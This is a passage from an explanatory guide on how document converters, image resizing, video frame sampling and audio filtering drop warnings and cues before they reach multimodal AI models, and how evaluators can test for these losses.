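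Once the colour was lost, the wording of the requirements gave little indication of which ones had been marked. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out marked requirements from their words alone. Given one marked and one unmarked requirement, it would rank the marked one higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that looked for urgent words did no better than chance. They call the 66% a ceiling for any method that ignores formatting, which is too strong, since a better classifier might beat it.

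To find out which formatting mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time and left the text unchanged. Removing highlighting lowered the average F1 per document by 0.302, and removing colour lowered it by 0.262. Removing bold, italics, strikethrough or typewriter-style fonts made almost no difference. Each removal lowered scores only for documents that used that kind of mark. For example, removing colour lowered F1 from 0.699 to 0.214 on documents with coloured requirements but left it at 0.694 on those with highlighted requirements.

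This result is partly built into the test. A requirement counted as marked only if it was red or highlighted, so bold or struck-out text could never be the right answer. The researchers argue that bold is too common to signal much, which is plausible, given that one document had over a thousand pieces of bold text. But strikethrough can reverse an instruction. In a separate check of 28 edits recorded with Word's "track changes" feature, plain-text extraction lost the value entirely in 16 cases and kept only the old value in three. The sample is small, but an outdated pressure limit can be as dangerous as a missing warning.

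Keeping the formatting accounts for most of the improvement. The existing tool docx2python, which passes colours and highlights through, scored 0.586 without any labels. Zhao and colleagues tested how much the labels add in an experiment whose design they fixed in advance. The labels raised the average F1 per document by 0.085, with a plausible range from 0.035 to 0.145, and the result was barely statistically significant.

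The loss appeared with all six models tested, five from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. None scored above 0.075 with plain text, but with formatting kept, scores ranged from 0.164 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.687 for Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 5 listed only 9% of the marked requirements, although 96% of those it listed were correct. Restoring the colour therefore lets a model find the marked rules but doesn't ensure that it will report them.

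Of the 6,462 documents, 32.8% contained red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that stated an obligation. In another 2.6%, the only marks were outside the main text, such as in footnotes or comments. These figures describe one public collection, and a company that never uses colour in its policies would lose much less in conversion. The formatting data don't show whether an author coloured a sentence as a warning or for some other reason. A check against images of the rendered pages agreed fairly well with the labels (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but no human annotators have checked the labels. Keeping the formatting roughly doubles the number of tokens the model has to process.

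### What else converters drop or change

A converter can also drop whole passages that are visible on the page. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) tested ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files by putting a unique string in each place where a file can hold text, then searching the extractors' output for the strings. In 31 kinds of place, the output of at least one extractor differed from what a person sees when opening the file normally. In 19 of these, an extractor included text that the person does not see, such as speaker notes. The other 12 are the ones that can hide a hazard, because an extractor dropped text that the person does see.

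Eight of the 12 were in Word files. Two popular tools, python-docx and Unstructured, left out headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, 56% had text in a footer, 24% in a header, 13% in a footnote and 12% in a text box. Many footers hold only a page number, but others mark the document as a draft or limit a procedure to one model of machine. A system that doesn't receive those footers will treat the draft as final or the procedure as general.

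A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000 because its author chose to show thousands. Six of the seven Excel extractors returned the stored number. If the column heading reads "in thousands", a model that combines the heading with the stored number will overstate the value a thousandfold. In 7% of the 917 spreadsheets in Li's sample, at least one displayed value differed materially from the stored one. Four of five PowerPoint extractors put the text boxes of a test slide in a different order from the one a reader would follow, which could separate a caution from the step it belongs to.

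Software that recognises the printed characters on scanned pages can misread digits and lose the layout that links a label to its value. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested five small open models on forms and receipts, using both clean text and the output of three recognition programs. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on clean text was not the best on recognised text. A buyer who compares models on clean text may therefore choose the wrong one for scans.

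Extracting text from PDFs loses formatting too. Zhao and colleagues used a public benchmark with 126 checks of whether an extractor keeps features such as bold or highlighting. Plain extraction found the words in 107 cases but kept the formatting in none.

Developers can miss these losses in their own software. Zhao and colleagues designed a converter to preserve what authors intended, but at first it dropped headers, footers, footnotes and document properties. They discovered this only when they ran a benchmark written by Microsoft.

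Li proposes an automatic check called Prism. It uses the Office file format's rules to work out what a person would see, then compares this with the extractor's output. It reports extra text, missing text, values that differ from the display, and changes of order. Applying the rules takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules don't determine the layout, as with floating text boxes, Prism renders the page in two different programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds.

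The check flagged five of 193 ordinary files. Li counts these as false alarms, although several were real differences. The low number does not prove that extractors rarely lose anything, since footers are common and several tools drop them. The test files may have contained few footers, or the check may have run against an extractor that keeps them. Prism's fast part does not yet cover PowerPoint content or the text in Excel charts. The check compares words, values and order, so it would probably not flag a red warning that was converted to ordinary text.

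### Comparing the page with the text the model receives

An evaluator can find most of the losses from conversion by comparing the original document with the converted text by hand, without access to the model's internals. The same comparison works for a recording and its transcript, or for a screen and its accessibility tree, the structured list of elements that many agents read.

1. Render the original. Open the file in the program its readers use and save every page as an image, including headers, footers and notes. The choice of program matters because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice can display the same file differently. For a spreadsheet, save the displayed values of every sheet.

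2. Print the exact text the model receives. Record it at the last step before the model, after any software that shortens the text or divides it into passages. Running the converter separately is not good enough, because some agents choose their tools afresh each time they open a file. If a vendor does not reveal the text, put a different nonsense word in the body, header, footnote and text box of a test file, and ask the assistant to list all the nonsense words. Any word it repeats must have reached it. A word it leaves out may have been lost on the way, or the assistant may just have failed to mention it.

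3. List every visible difference. Go through the images and the text side by side and note missing words, colours, highlights, struck-out text, changed numbers, altered order, and labels that have come apart from their values. Software can find missing words faster than a person can, but somebody has to look at the colours. Real documents may not contain every feature, so it helps to add a test file that uses each of them once.

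4. Test the differences that change what a reader should do. A blue company heading that turns black can be ignored, whereas a red "do not" or a crossed-out limit cannot. For each difference that matters, make a copy of the document without the mark and convert both versions.

If the two converted texts are identical, the documents form an exact collision and testing the model is unnecessary. If the texts differ, testers can give both to the model with a question whose right answer depends on the mark, such as which rules the author wanted staff to check first. If the model answers wrongly, a same-input human test will show whether the mark is still recognisable in the converted text.

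The comparison has to be repeated whenever the converter changes, even if the change is meant as an improvement. One version of Zhao and colleagues' converter added colour markers to ordinary black text in tables, so the model received marks that no reader of the page would have seen.

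## Checking images and video

An evaluator can check a picture, like converted text, by looking at what the model receives. People often skip this because the original photograph looks fine on their own screen. A hazard can fall outside the camera's view, shrink until nobody could read it, or end up in one small patch with a lot of other detail. The encoder can then lose it, and in a video it can also fall between two frames. An evaluator can check the view, the resizing and the frame sampling with arithmetic and a look at the files, but checking the patches and the encoder requires tests on the model itself.

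### What the camera covers

An evaluator should look for the hazard in the camera's picture, because a fixed camera records only one view, while people can turn their heads and walk around obstacles. A pillar may block the camera's view of a sign that is obvious from the factory floor.

A wide lens covers more of the scene but leaves fewer pixels for each object. At 10 metres, a 90-degree lens covers a strip 20 metres wide. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, each metre gets 50 pixels, and a letter 10 centimetres high gets 5. A 45-degree lens would give the same letter 12 pixels but cover only 8.3 metres. Very wide lenses also distort the picture. OpenAI warns developers that its models handle panoramic and fisheye images poorly, and many ceiling cameras produce fisheye images.

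Cropping narrows the view again. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, advises against cutting out important context just to make text larger. In the earlier example, cropping the technician's photograph to the serial-number plate would make the number easier to read but would cut out the "do not start" tag.

### How resizing shrinks lettering

If software reduces a picture from width W to width w, something h pixels high becomes

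h × w / W

pixels high. Lettering 20 pixels high in a photo 4,000 pixels wide is therefore 5 pixels high when the photo is reduced to 1,000. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, so it needs at least five rows of pixels, and even then the bars have to line up exactly with the rows. In a photograph they almost never do.

How much a picture shrinks depends on the vendor, the model and the setting. The table gives widths calculated from the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI document, for a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels with lettering 20 pixels high.

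| Model and setting | Limit | Width of the photo afterwards | Height of the lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "auto" or "original" | 65,535 pixels a side | 4,000 | 20 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 blocks of 28 × 28 | about 2,210 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 blocks of 32 × 32 | about 1,830 | 9 |
| Older Claude models | 1,568 pixels a side and 1,568 blocks of 28 × 28 | about 1,270 | 6 |
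| GPT-5.1, "auto" or "high" | 768 pixels on the shorter side | 1,024 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 pixels a side | 512 | 2.6 |

The names of OpenAI's image settings are misleading. "Auto" is equivalent to "high" on GPT-5.4 and to "original" on GPT-5.5. On "low", GPT-5.4 accepts pictures up to 2,048 pixels wide, so "low" can preserve more detail than "high". A developer who switches models without changing any other code may change the size of every picture.

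The developer's software may also shrink pictures before the vendor does. Larger pictures cost more, up to about three times as much on Anthropic's newer models, and Anthropic recommends shrinking them when an application doesn't need the detail. Heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read even at full size. The picture to examine is therefore the one the program sends, shrunk according to the vendor's rule.

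Developers can turn some of these silent losses into errors that somebody will notice, though rejected images are a nuisance. Anthropic lets them mark an image so that its service rejects it if it is too large, instead of shrinking it. GPT-6 Astra, when set to "original," rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 blocks.

### Dividing the picture into patches

The blocks in the table are called patches. The model turns each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers that works like a token of text. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels can contain three or four lines of 5-pixel lettering, all represented by a single token. A token can hold a lot of detail, so the lettering can still be readable, but small details share the token's limited capacity with whatever surrounds them.

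Evaluators also have reason to test the hazard in different positions, because the encoder processes an image in patches. A small tag may fall inside one patch or straddle the corner where four meet. The encoder receives different pieces in each case, although a person would notice no difference between the two pictures.

Google's Gemini 3 models represent a still image with about 1,120 tokens by default and a frame of video with about 70, according to Google's guide to resolution settings. If the tokens were spread evenly over a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each would cover a square about 43 pixels wide in the still image and about 172 pixels wide in the video. Developers can raise the video figure to 280 tokens, which would shrink each square to about 86 pixels wide. A model that can read a sign in a photograph may therefore be unable to read it in a video of the same scene, so tests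 on still images do not cover a system that will process a camera feed.

### Simple shapes that models misjudged

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could handle details that are large enough to see but close together. Their BlindTest has seven tasks with simple shapes, such as judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and naming the circled letter in a word. The researchers expected people to score 100%, and guessing would score 24%. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude averaged 58%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

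The models could read the words and recognise a red circle when each appeared alone, but they struggled when shapes touched or nearly touched. Adding space between overlapping circles raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them by 63 points. Small images were not the cause, at least for the crossing lines, since the models did about equally well at three image sizes. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did no better than the others.

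To find out where the information was lost, the researchers trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models. On the questions about circles and crossing lines, the probes were at least 99.47% accurate before and after the adapter that passes the picture to the language model. So in these models, the encoder's output contained the answer, but the language model failed to use it. The probes covered only two of the seven tasks. They also don't show why GPT-4o or Claude failed, because nobody outside the vendors could run them on the four commercial models.

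GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven harder and better-known benchmarks but scored 50% on BlindTest, where Gemini scored 58%. A buyer who relied on those seven benchmarks would have picked the weaker model for judging whether a barrier touches a wall or leaves a gap.

These results are two years old, and the four models have long had successors. The September 2026 comparison described below includes BlindTest among its 55 benchmarks, but its main results combine BlindTest scores with those from other benchmarks, so they don't show how much of the weakness remains. The images and code are public, so evaluators can run the test to find out.

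### Events that fall between frames

Most models that accept video receive a series of still frames. If software takes N evenly spaced frames from a video of length D, the gap between frames is D/N. An event of length d that starts at a random moment appears in at least one frame with probability

min(1, d × N / D).

Sixteen frames spaced evenly across a 135-second video are about 8.4 seconds apart, so a 5-second event has a 59% chance of appearing in one of them. In an hour-long video, sixteen frames are 225 seconds apart and the chance falls to about 2%. A person watching either video would have five seconds to notice the event.

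| Frames | Length of video | Gap between frames | Chance that a frame shows a 5-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 135 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 59% |
| 16 | 1 hour | 225 seconds | 2% |
| 600 | 1 hour | 6 seconds | 83% |
| 1,500 | 1 hour | 2.4 seconds | 100%, in two or three frames |
| 3,600 | 1 hour | 1 second | 100%, in about five frames |

The larger frame counts match what vendors now allow. Claude uses only the first frame of an animated file, so a developer has to cut a video into stills. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images in a request, or 100 for models with a smaller context window (the amount of input a model can handle at once). OpenAI accepts up to 1,500. In practice, the context window or the limit on request size may lower these maximums. To be sure of capturing at least one frame of any 5-second event in an hour of video, a developer needs 720 frames, more than one request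 to Claude can hold.

Gemini models sample video at one frame a second by default, according to Google's video guide, which warns that this can miss detail in fast action. An event that lasts half a second has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame. If a warning light flashes exactly once a second, every frame shows it at the same point in its cycle, so it looks permanently on or off, depending on when the sampling starts. Developers can set a higher rate.

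Google also offers an "agentic" mode for some Gemini models, in which the model reads the transcript and loads only the parts of the video needed to answer the user's question. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality on long videos, and recommends the mode as a starting point. But if a user asks for a summary of what the foreman said, the model may never load the seconds in which cargo slips from a crane behind him. Google recommends the fixed-rate mode when every frame matters, and monitoring for hazards nobody has asked about is such a case. The fixed rate is also easier to check, because although the response in agentic mode lists the model's loading steps, Google's sample response does not show which seconds of video each step loaded.

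*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models and found that video models that sample few frames often leave out content plain to any viewer.

### Shapes that only motion reveals

Some information in a video exists only in the changes between frames, so no single frame shows it. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, built a test called SpookyBench from 451 such videos. In the videos of words, random dots fill the screen. The dots inside the letters drift one way and the dots outside drift the other way, so a viewer can easily read the word while the video plays but sees only noise when it is paused. Six people identified 98% of the words, objects and scenes, while every model tested scored 0%.

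Later models have not changed that result so far. The researchers added Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, which also scored zero. The project's page, *Time Blindness* (2026), lists 0% for more than 25 models. The published results do not include any frontier models from late 2026.

A model could score zero because it can't perceive what the video shows or because the frame rate is too low to show it. To separate these causes, the researchers showed people the same videos at lower frame rates. People's accuracy was about 95% at 20 or 30 frames a second, 59% at 10, 13% at 5, and zero at one frame a second. At that lowest rate the information never reaches the viewer, so a model cannot do better. Four models, including GPT-4o, still scored zero when they received the videos at up to 30 frames a second, so a low frame rate was not the whole explanation for their failure. If the researchers left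 Gemini at its default of one frame a second, its zero is not evidence about the model, because people also score zero at that rate.

Training two open models on 400 of the videos didn't help. But when the researchers used ordinary motion-detection software to outline the moving areas in each frame, GPT-4o's score rose from zero to 59%. The outlines put the motion into each still picture, where the model could use it. They helped little with videos of complex moving scenes, on which GPT-4o scored only 3.5%.

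Few real hazards look like drifting noise. A person collapsing or a vehicle rolling backwards is visible in any single frame, and a model can often guess the movement from posture or position. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used footage closer to the ordinary kind to test whether eight models could identify which of six ways a camera was moving. People got 98% right and the models 14–24%, where guessing would give 17%. In videos from cars that changed lanes, people reached an F1 of 100% and the models 14–31%. Most of the errors were lane changes that the models missed, answering that the car had stayed in its lane. Cars usually do, so the models may have been giving the most likely answer without relying on the video. The best model in the camera movement test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

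### How current models compare with people

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested six frontier systems on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored best in every row of the table except video, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did slightly better. The human scores come from the benchmarks' creators.

| Ability | Best system | Weakest of the six | People |
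|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 93.8 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3 | 95.8 |
| Video understanding | 75.6 | 53.0 | 82.6 |
| Understanding driving scenes | 80.8 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| Telling fine details apart | 86.1 | 64.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 69.6 | 98.9 |

All six systems read text nearly as well as people or slightly better. In two-dimensional spatial reasoning, only GPT-6 Astra matched people, and the next best system scored 89.1. The gap between systems and people was widest in recognition, at about 22 points. Rasheed and colleagues chose benchmarks on which frontier systems still had room to improve, so a score of 77 does not mean that a system fails to recognise a quarter of everyday objects.

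Metric depth, which means judging distances in real units, has no human score for comparison. GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.63, against 0.44 for a model built for the task. A system that has to judge whether a forklift is two or four metres from a worker should probably not rely on a general-purpose model alone.

A deployed system may score lower than these figures, because Rasheed and colleagues used each system's strongest suitable reasoning setting. Extra reasoning cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest setting and sometimes helped only a little. Tool use added at most a fifth to the cost in the comparisons with and without it. GPT-6 Astra counted better when it used a tool to point at each object first.

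The comparison also suggests that AI may change the contents of a blurred picture when restoring it. When Rasheed and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and an image model brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five, pins appeared on an empty lane, and the writing on a banner changed. A restored warning tag could look sharp but carry words that the software made up.

Newer models have appeared since September. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, ranks models in *Vision Evals* (2026). In November, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% over five tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 86.5%. The ranking includes no human scores, so it can't show whether the gaps in counting and recognition have closed.

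### Finding where detection falls off

The first check is the same-input human test. The tester gets the images the program sends, reduced to the size the vendor uses. The tester may enlarge them, since enlarging adds no information. For video, the tester gets only the frames the model gets and may not play the recording.

If the tester can find the hazard, the next step is to measure how small, off-center or brief it can be before the model misses it. A model that reports a large, central, long-lasting hazard may still miss a small or brief one. The tester therefore varies one property at a time, runs the model on matched pairs with and without the hazard, and plots how often the model reports it. The pictures without the hazard show how often the model raises a false alarm.

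The useful measure of size is the height of the lettering in the image the model receives. The invented results below show how to read a plot that uses this measure.

| Height of the lettering | 5 pixels | 8 pixels | 12 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who find the warning | 10% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Model reports the warning | 5% | 30% | 80% | 98% |

When the letters are 5 pixels high, almost nobody can read the warning, so the picture needs more pixels. At 8 pixels, most people can read it but the model usually misses it, which suggests the problem is the model. The system becomes dependable only at around 20 pixels. With the 90-degree lens described earlier and a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a 10-centimetre letter is 20 pixels high at a distance of 2.5 metres. If workers hang their warning tags 6 metres from the camera, the system will miss most of them, and the evaluator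 can report this before anyone installs it.

When testing event duration, the sampling formula gives an upper limit to compare with the results. With frames 8.4 seconds apart, at most 59% of 5-second events can appear in a frame. If the model reports 57% of all 5-second events, it is detecting nearly every event that appears in its frames, and only more frames will help. If it reports 30%, it is missing about half of the events in its frames, and more frames will solve only part of the problem. The events must start at random moments, because an event that always starts at the tenth second will fall on a frame every time or never. A model may exceed the limit if an event leaves traces, such as a spill on the floor, so the evaluator should check what the later frames show.

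Longer videos need their own test, even at a constant frame rate, because the model has to find the event among more frames. TimeScope, an open benchmark described on software developer Willison's blog, inserts clips of 5 to 10 seconds into videos that last from one minute to eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 100% on videos up to about 20 minutes long but not on longer ones, so a test on five-minute recordings would have missed the problem.

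To test position, the evaluator places the same hazard at the centre, edges and corners of the picture, then shifts it by half a patch (14 pixels for Claude, 16 for GPT-6 Astra). In a video, the hazard should also appear near the start, middle and end. If both people and the model detect the hazard less often in one corner, the lens may be blurring that corner. If only the model misses it there, the installer can at least aim the camera so that hazards usually appear nearer the centre.

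## Checking sound

Voice assistants come in two designs. In a transcribing system, speech-recognition software converts the caller's words to text, a language model answers the text, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. In a direct-audio system, the model's encoder receives the sound itself. Either design can miss paralinguistic cues, which are information in how somebody speaks, such as a whisper or a voice strained by pain. A transcribing system normally loses these cues and any background alarm during transcription, so they never reach the language model. A direct-audio system can keep them but still answer as if they were absent.

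### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a home-care service phones a client every morning, and she says "I'm fine, you don't need to send anyone." If she whispers it one morning, the transcript will be the same as on any other day. The whispered call and a normal call form an exact collision, so the language model cannot tell them apart. The same happens if she speaks normally while a smoke alarm sounds in her kitchen, unless the transcriber adds a label for the alarm.

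OpenAI's first voice mode for ChatGPT transcribed speech and lost tone, emotion and background noise, according to Lü Qian (2026), in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In May 2024 the company introduced GPT-4o, which takes in audio directly. Other companies still sell transcribing systems, including AssemblyAI, which offers developers a voice agent that can isolate the main speaker and suppress other sound before transcription, so that it responds "to the caller and not the room". That helps when the caller is in a café, but much less when the background sound is a sign of danger, such as a fire in her kitchen.

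A transcript is a poor record of the input to a direct-audio system. OpenAI's Realtime service, which developers use to build voice agents, can provide a transcript during a conversation, but separate software writes it. OpenAI tells developers to treat it as guidance rather than "precisely what the model heard". An alarm missing from the transcript may therefore still have reached the model.

### Filters that can remove alarms

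Both designs often clean up the sound first. Noise-suppression software typically splits sound into frequency bands, estimates how much of each band is speech, and turns down the rest. A siren isn't speech, so an effective suppressor may remove it. *Automatic Conflict Detection in Police Body-Worn Audio* (2017), which describes software for finding arguments in police recordings, counts sirens as noise, along with closing doors and police radio. The software runs its filter three times to remove the remaining noise.

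In tests for *Environment-aware Reconfigurable Noise Suppression* (2020), a suppressor cut air-conditioner noise by about 24 decibels, to roughly a sixteenth of its original amplitude, and living-room noise by about 37 decibels, to roughly a seventieth. But none of the nine noises tested was an alarm, and an alarm that beeps or wails may survive a filter that removes a steady hum. Direct measurements of how often suppressors remove alarms are hard to find. The risk is mostly inferred from how the software works, so evaluators will have to measure it on their own systems.

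Turning noise suppression off may do less harm than developers expect. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) found that removing noise from recordings made modern medical transcription worse. On recordings with artificial hiss, cleaning raised Gemini's error rate from 11% to 58%, although the increase was smaller with other kinds of noise. One suggested reason is that cleaning removes fine detail in the sound, including rhythm and pitch. In OpenAI's Realtime service, the noise filter acts before the model receives the sound. Developers can switch it off or set its strength between 0 and 1. It defaults to full strength when first switched on.

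A voice detector, which determines when somebody is speaking and when the model should answer, can also drop sounds. OpenAI's simpler detector works by volume and, by default, keeps only 300 milliseconds of sound from before the speech it detects. If a smoke alarm with a low battery chirps a second before the caller speaks, the chirp would apparently be left out. Developers can raise the detector's threshold for noisy rooms, but then a whisper is less likely to start a response. Most audio models also respond only when asked a question. *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (2026) describes this as inadequate for continuous monitoring, such as alerting a deaf person to a particular sound.

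Developers can reduce these losses by having the system check for alarms first. *UbiHearo* (2026), a phone-based system for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, classifies a sound as a siren if at least 35% of its energy lies between 400 and 2,000 hertz and the sound oscillates over time. It classifies a sound as an alarm if at least 30% of the energy lies between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz and the peaks repeat. Either result overrides the later checks for speech and noise. These fixed thresholds could still miss an alarm at an unusual pitch, so they need testing too.

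### Cues that reach the model but not the answer

An alarm that gets past the filters may still not affect what the assistant says. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) tested five models on recordings of speech with another sound in the background. When asked to describe the audio, the models seldom mentioned the background sound, and in 75% of the wrong answers they transcribed the speech and left out the other sound. They did much better when asked directly about the background. In a related test, sounds grew louder or quieter, as a siren does when it approaches or moves away. GPT-4o described the change correctly in 11% of cases when asked for a general description and in 49% when asked a direct question.

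These are older models, and continuous mixing probably made the task harder than everyday listening. The models identified background sounds more often in a small set of natural recordings, where those sounds came and went.

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced tone of voice through four open models. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles: ordinary, carefully enunciated, happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispered. At each layer they trained a linear probe to classify the style, and tested it on a speaker left out of the training. In the later layers of the encoders, the best probes were right 82–85% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

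The researchers then asked three of the models (all but Whisper, which only transcribes) to describe the speaker's tone, and matched the answers to the styles by keyword. The models named the right tone 20–54% of the time.

| Model | Correct tone in the answer | Whispers recognised | Leakage ratio | Leakage ratio, sentences in seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.7% | 1.2% | 97.7% | 78.7% |
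| Chroma | 22.6% | 14.8% | 84.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53.7% | 93.9% | 27.2% | 2.0% |

The gap between probes and answers somewhat overstates the loss. The probes had learned the seven labels, whereas the models answered in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, described some sad speech as "sleepy", which counted as wrong. Whispering allows a fairer comparison, because the question gave "whispering" as a possible answer. Qwen2-Audio still recognised almost no whispers, even though a probe could read the style from its final layers nearly 80% of the time.

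The leakage ratio measures how far the tone a model names depends on the words instead of the delivery. Write t̂ for the tone the model names, x for the words and e for the style. NMI is mutual information rescaled to run from 0, for no connection, to 1. Then

leakage ratio = NMI(t̂, x) / (NMI(t̂, x) + NMI(t̂, e)).

The share of the measured connection that was with the words, rather than the delivery, is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056), or 97.7%, for Qwen2-Audio and 0.1399 / (0.1399 + 0.3740), or 27.2%, for Qwen2.5-Omni. The 97.7% figure does not mean that the words determined 97.7% of Qwen2-Audio's answers. As an example of answers that matched the words, Qwen2-Audio called the speaker of "Go to hell!" angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles, and Chroma answered "angry" in all seven, even when the speaker was laughing.

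The recordings contained far more sentences than styles, which raises the ratio, so Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven groups and recalculated it. The three models kept their order, but Chroma went from depending mostly on the words to depending mostly on the delivery, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Koduru and colleagues credit Qwen2.5-Omni's better result to its training, which included producing speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the model's adapter also differs from Qwen2-Audio's, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference caused the better result. All four models are small, with at most about seven billion parameters, and their scores are weak evidence of how commercial voice systems would perform.

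*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested whether seven models, including commercial systems, could tell from a recording whether the speaker was in pain. The 4,658 recordings came from 51 people who put a hand in near-freezing water, or in warm water for comparison. The speakers read out sentences unrelated to pain and also stated their pain rating aloud. The score averages accuracy on the recordings with and without pain, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

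On the neutral sentences, every model scored between 48% and just over 50%. When the speakers stated their rating, gpt-realtime scored 98.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.7%. Giving the models 20 labelled recordings of the same speaker, or a second recording for comparison, raised no model's score by more than six points.

Models that score 50% can behave very differently. Most of the models answered "no pain" almost every time, but gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the recordings without pain. An evaluator who tested gpt-realtime only on people in pain could have concluded that it detected pain well.

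The recordings did contain some evidence of pain. A probe on an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 74.1%, and a conventional classifier that used measurements of the sound scored 65.7%. But the listeners in the study compared qualities such as pitch and loudness rather than judging pain, so it is unclear how well people would have detected it. If most listeners could not detect the pain either, the models' failure would not be a blind spot in the sense used here.

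The models differed more when comparing pitch and loudness. People could almost always tell which of two altered clips was higher-pitched or louder. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 100% of the time on pitch and 96% on loudness, while gpt-realtime was right 57% and 54% of the time. Gemini could detect large differences in qualities that change with pain, but did not use them to infer pain.

Li and colleagues then wrote the measured pitch, loudness and other cues into the prompt, with an explanation of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro heard two recordings of the same sentence and had to pick the one in which the speaker was more likely to be in pain. Adding the measurements to the recordings and transcripts raised its score from 49.5% to 81.7%. It scored 89.4% with the measurements alone, so the sound added nothing useful. The benefit vanished when the model had no second recording of the same speaker for comparison,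 as is usual when a stranger calls.

### When the voice should change the response

Recognising a cue is useful only if the assistant then responds sensibly. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that are harmless from an ordinary adult but need a different response in another voice or setting. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or somebody with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro, the best system overall. The last two columns show how often its response took account of the cue, first when the cue was only in the sound and then when the researchers also stated it in writing.

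| Cue | People who identified it | Model identified it when asked | Response took account of the sound | Response took account of the written cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 98.5% | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Slurred speech | 98.0% | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 99.0% | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Angry speaker | 91.2% | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

The gap was wider in other models. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified a child's voice 90% of the time but took account of it in only 0.5% of responses. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request from a child as if an adult had made it. Results for one cue also do not carry over to another. When other people were audible during a private question, Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases, far more often than it adapted to a child.

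Some of these failures depend on how Wang and colleagues define a good response. A response got credit only if it named the cue, so a cautious answer that did not mention the child's voice got no credit. Gemini 3 Pro seldom tried to calm an angry speaker, even when the prompt stated the anger in writing, but not everyone would agree that it should. On the other hand, the models had help that they would not get in ordinary use, because the cues were deliberately prominent and the prompt reminded the models that voice and background might matter. Most of the speech was synthetic. When the researchers re-recorded some of the safety and privacy conditions with human speakers, average scores changed by about three points at most, but those conditions did not include a child speaking or slurred speech.

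Evidence about the newest voice products is still thin. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-realtime in January 2027 and already offers gpt-realtime-2.1. In September 2026 it also gave developers GPT-Live-1, which can process incoming sound while it is speaking, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Buyers of current systems can start with *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), which ranks Gemini 3.8 Live, gpt-realtime-2.1 and Grok Voice on decisions that should depend on the speaker's voice. In one case in *Omni-Life* (November 2026), Qwen3.5 Plus had to report a doorbell while somebody was talking in the background, but it repeated the talk and missed the doorbell. A single case cannot show how common the error is, but Iyer and colleagues found the same error in older models.

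### Audio models as judges

An evaluator with thousands of spoken replies to score may want to use an audio model as the judge, but that model may have the same blind spot as the system under test. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) produced 189 sentences in two emotional tones each and wrote a suitable reply for each tone. When Gemini 3 Pro received both recordings and both replies, it matched them correctly 91.0% of the time. When it received one recording and had to choose between the replies, which is how judges normally work, it was right only 65.3% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The prompts in both tests told the model to attend to emotion. Without that instruction, it scored 55.2% on single recordings.

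Gemini 3 Pro chose the wrong reply in 26% of the cases where it could both name the emotion and, in a separate test, pick the right reply from a written description of that emotion. A judge that recognizes emotions well can therefore still be a poor judge of replies.

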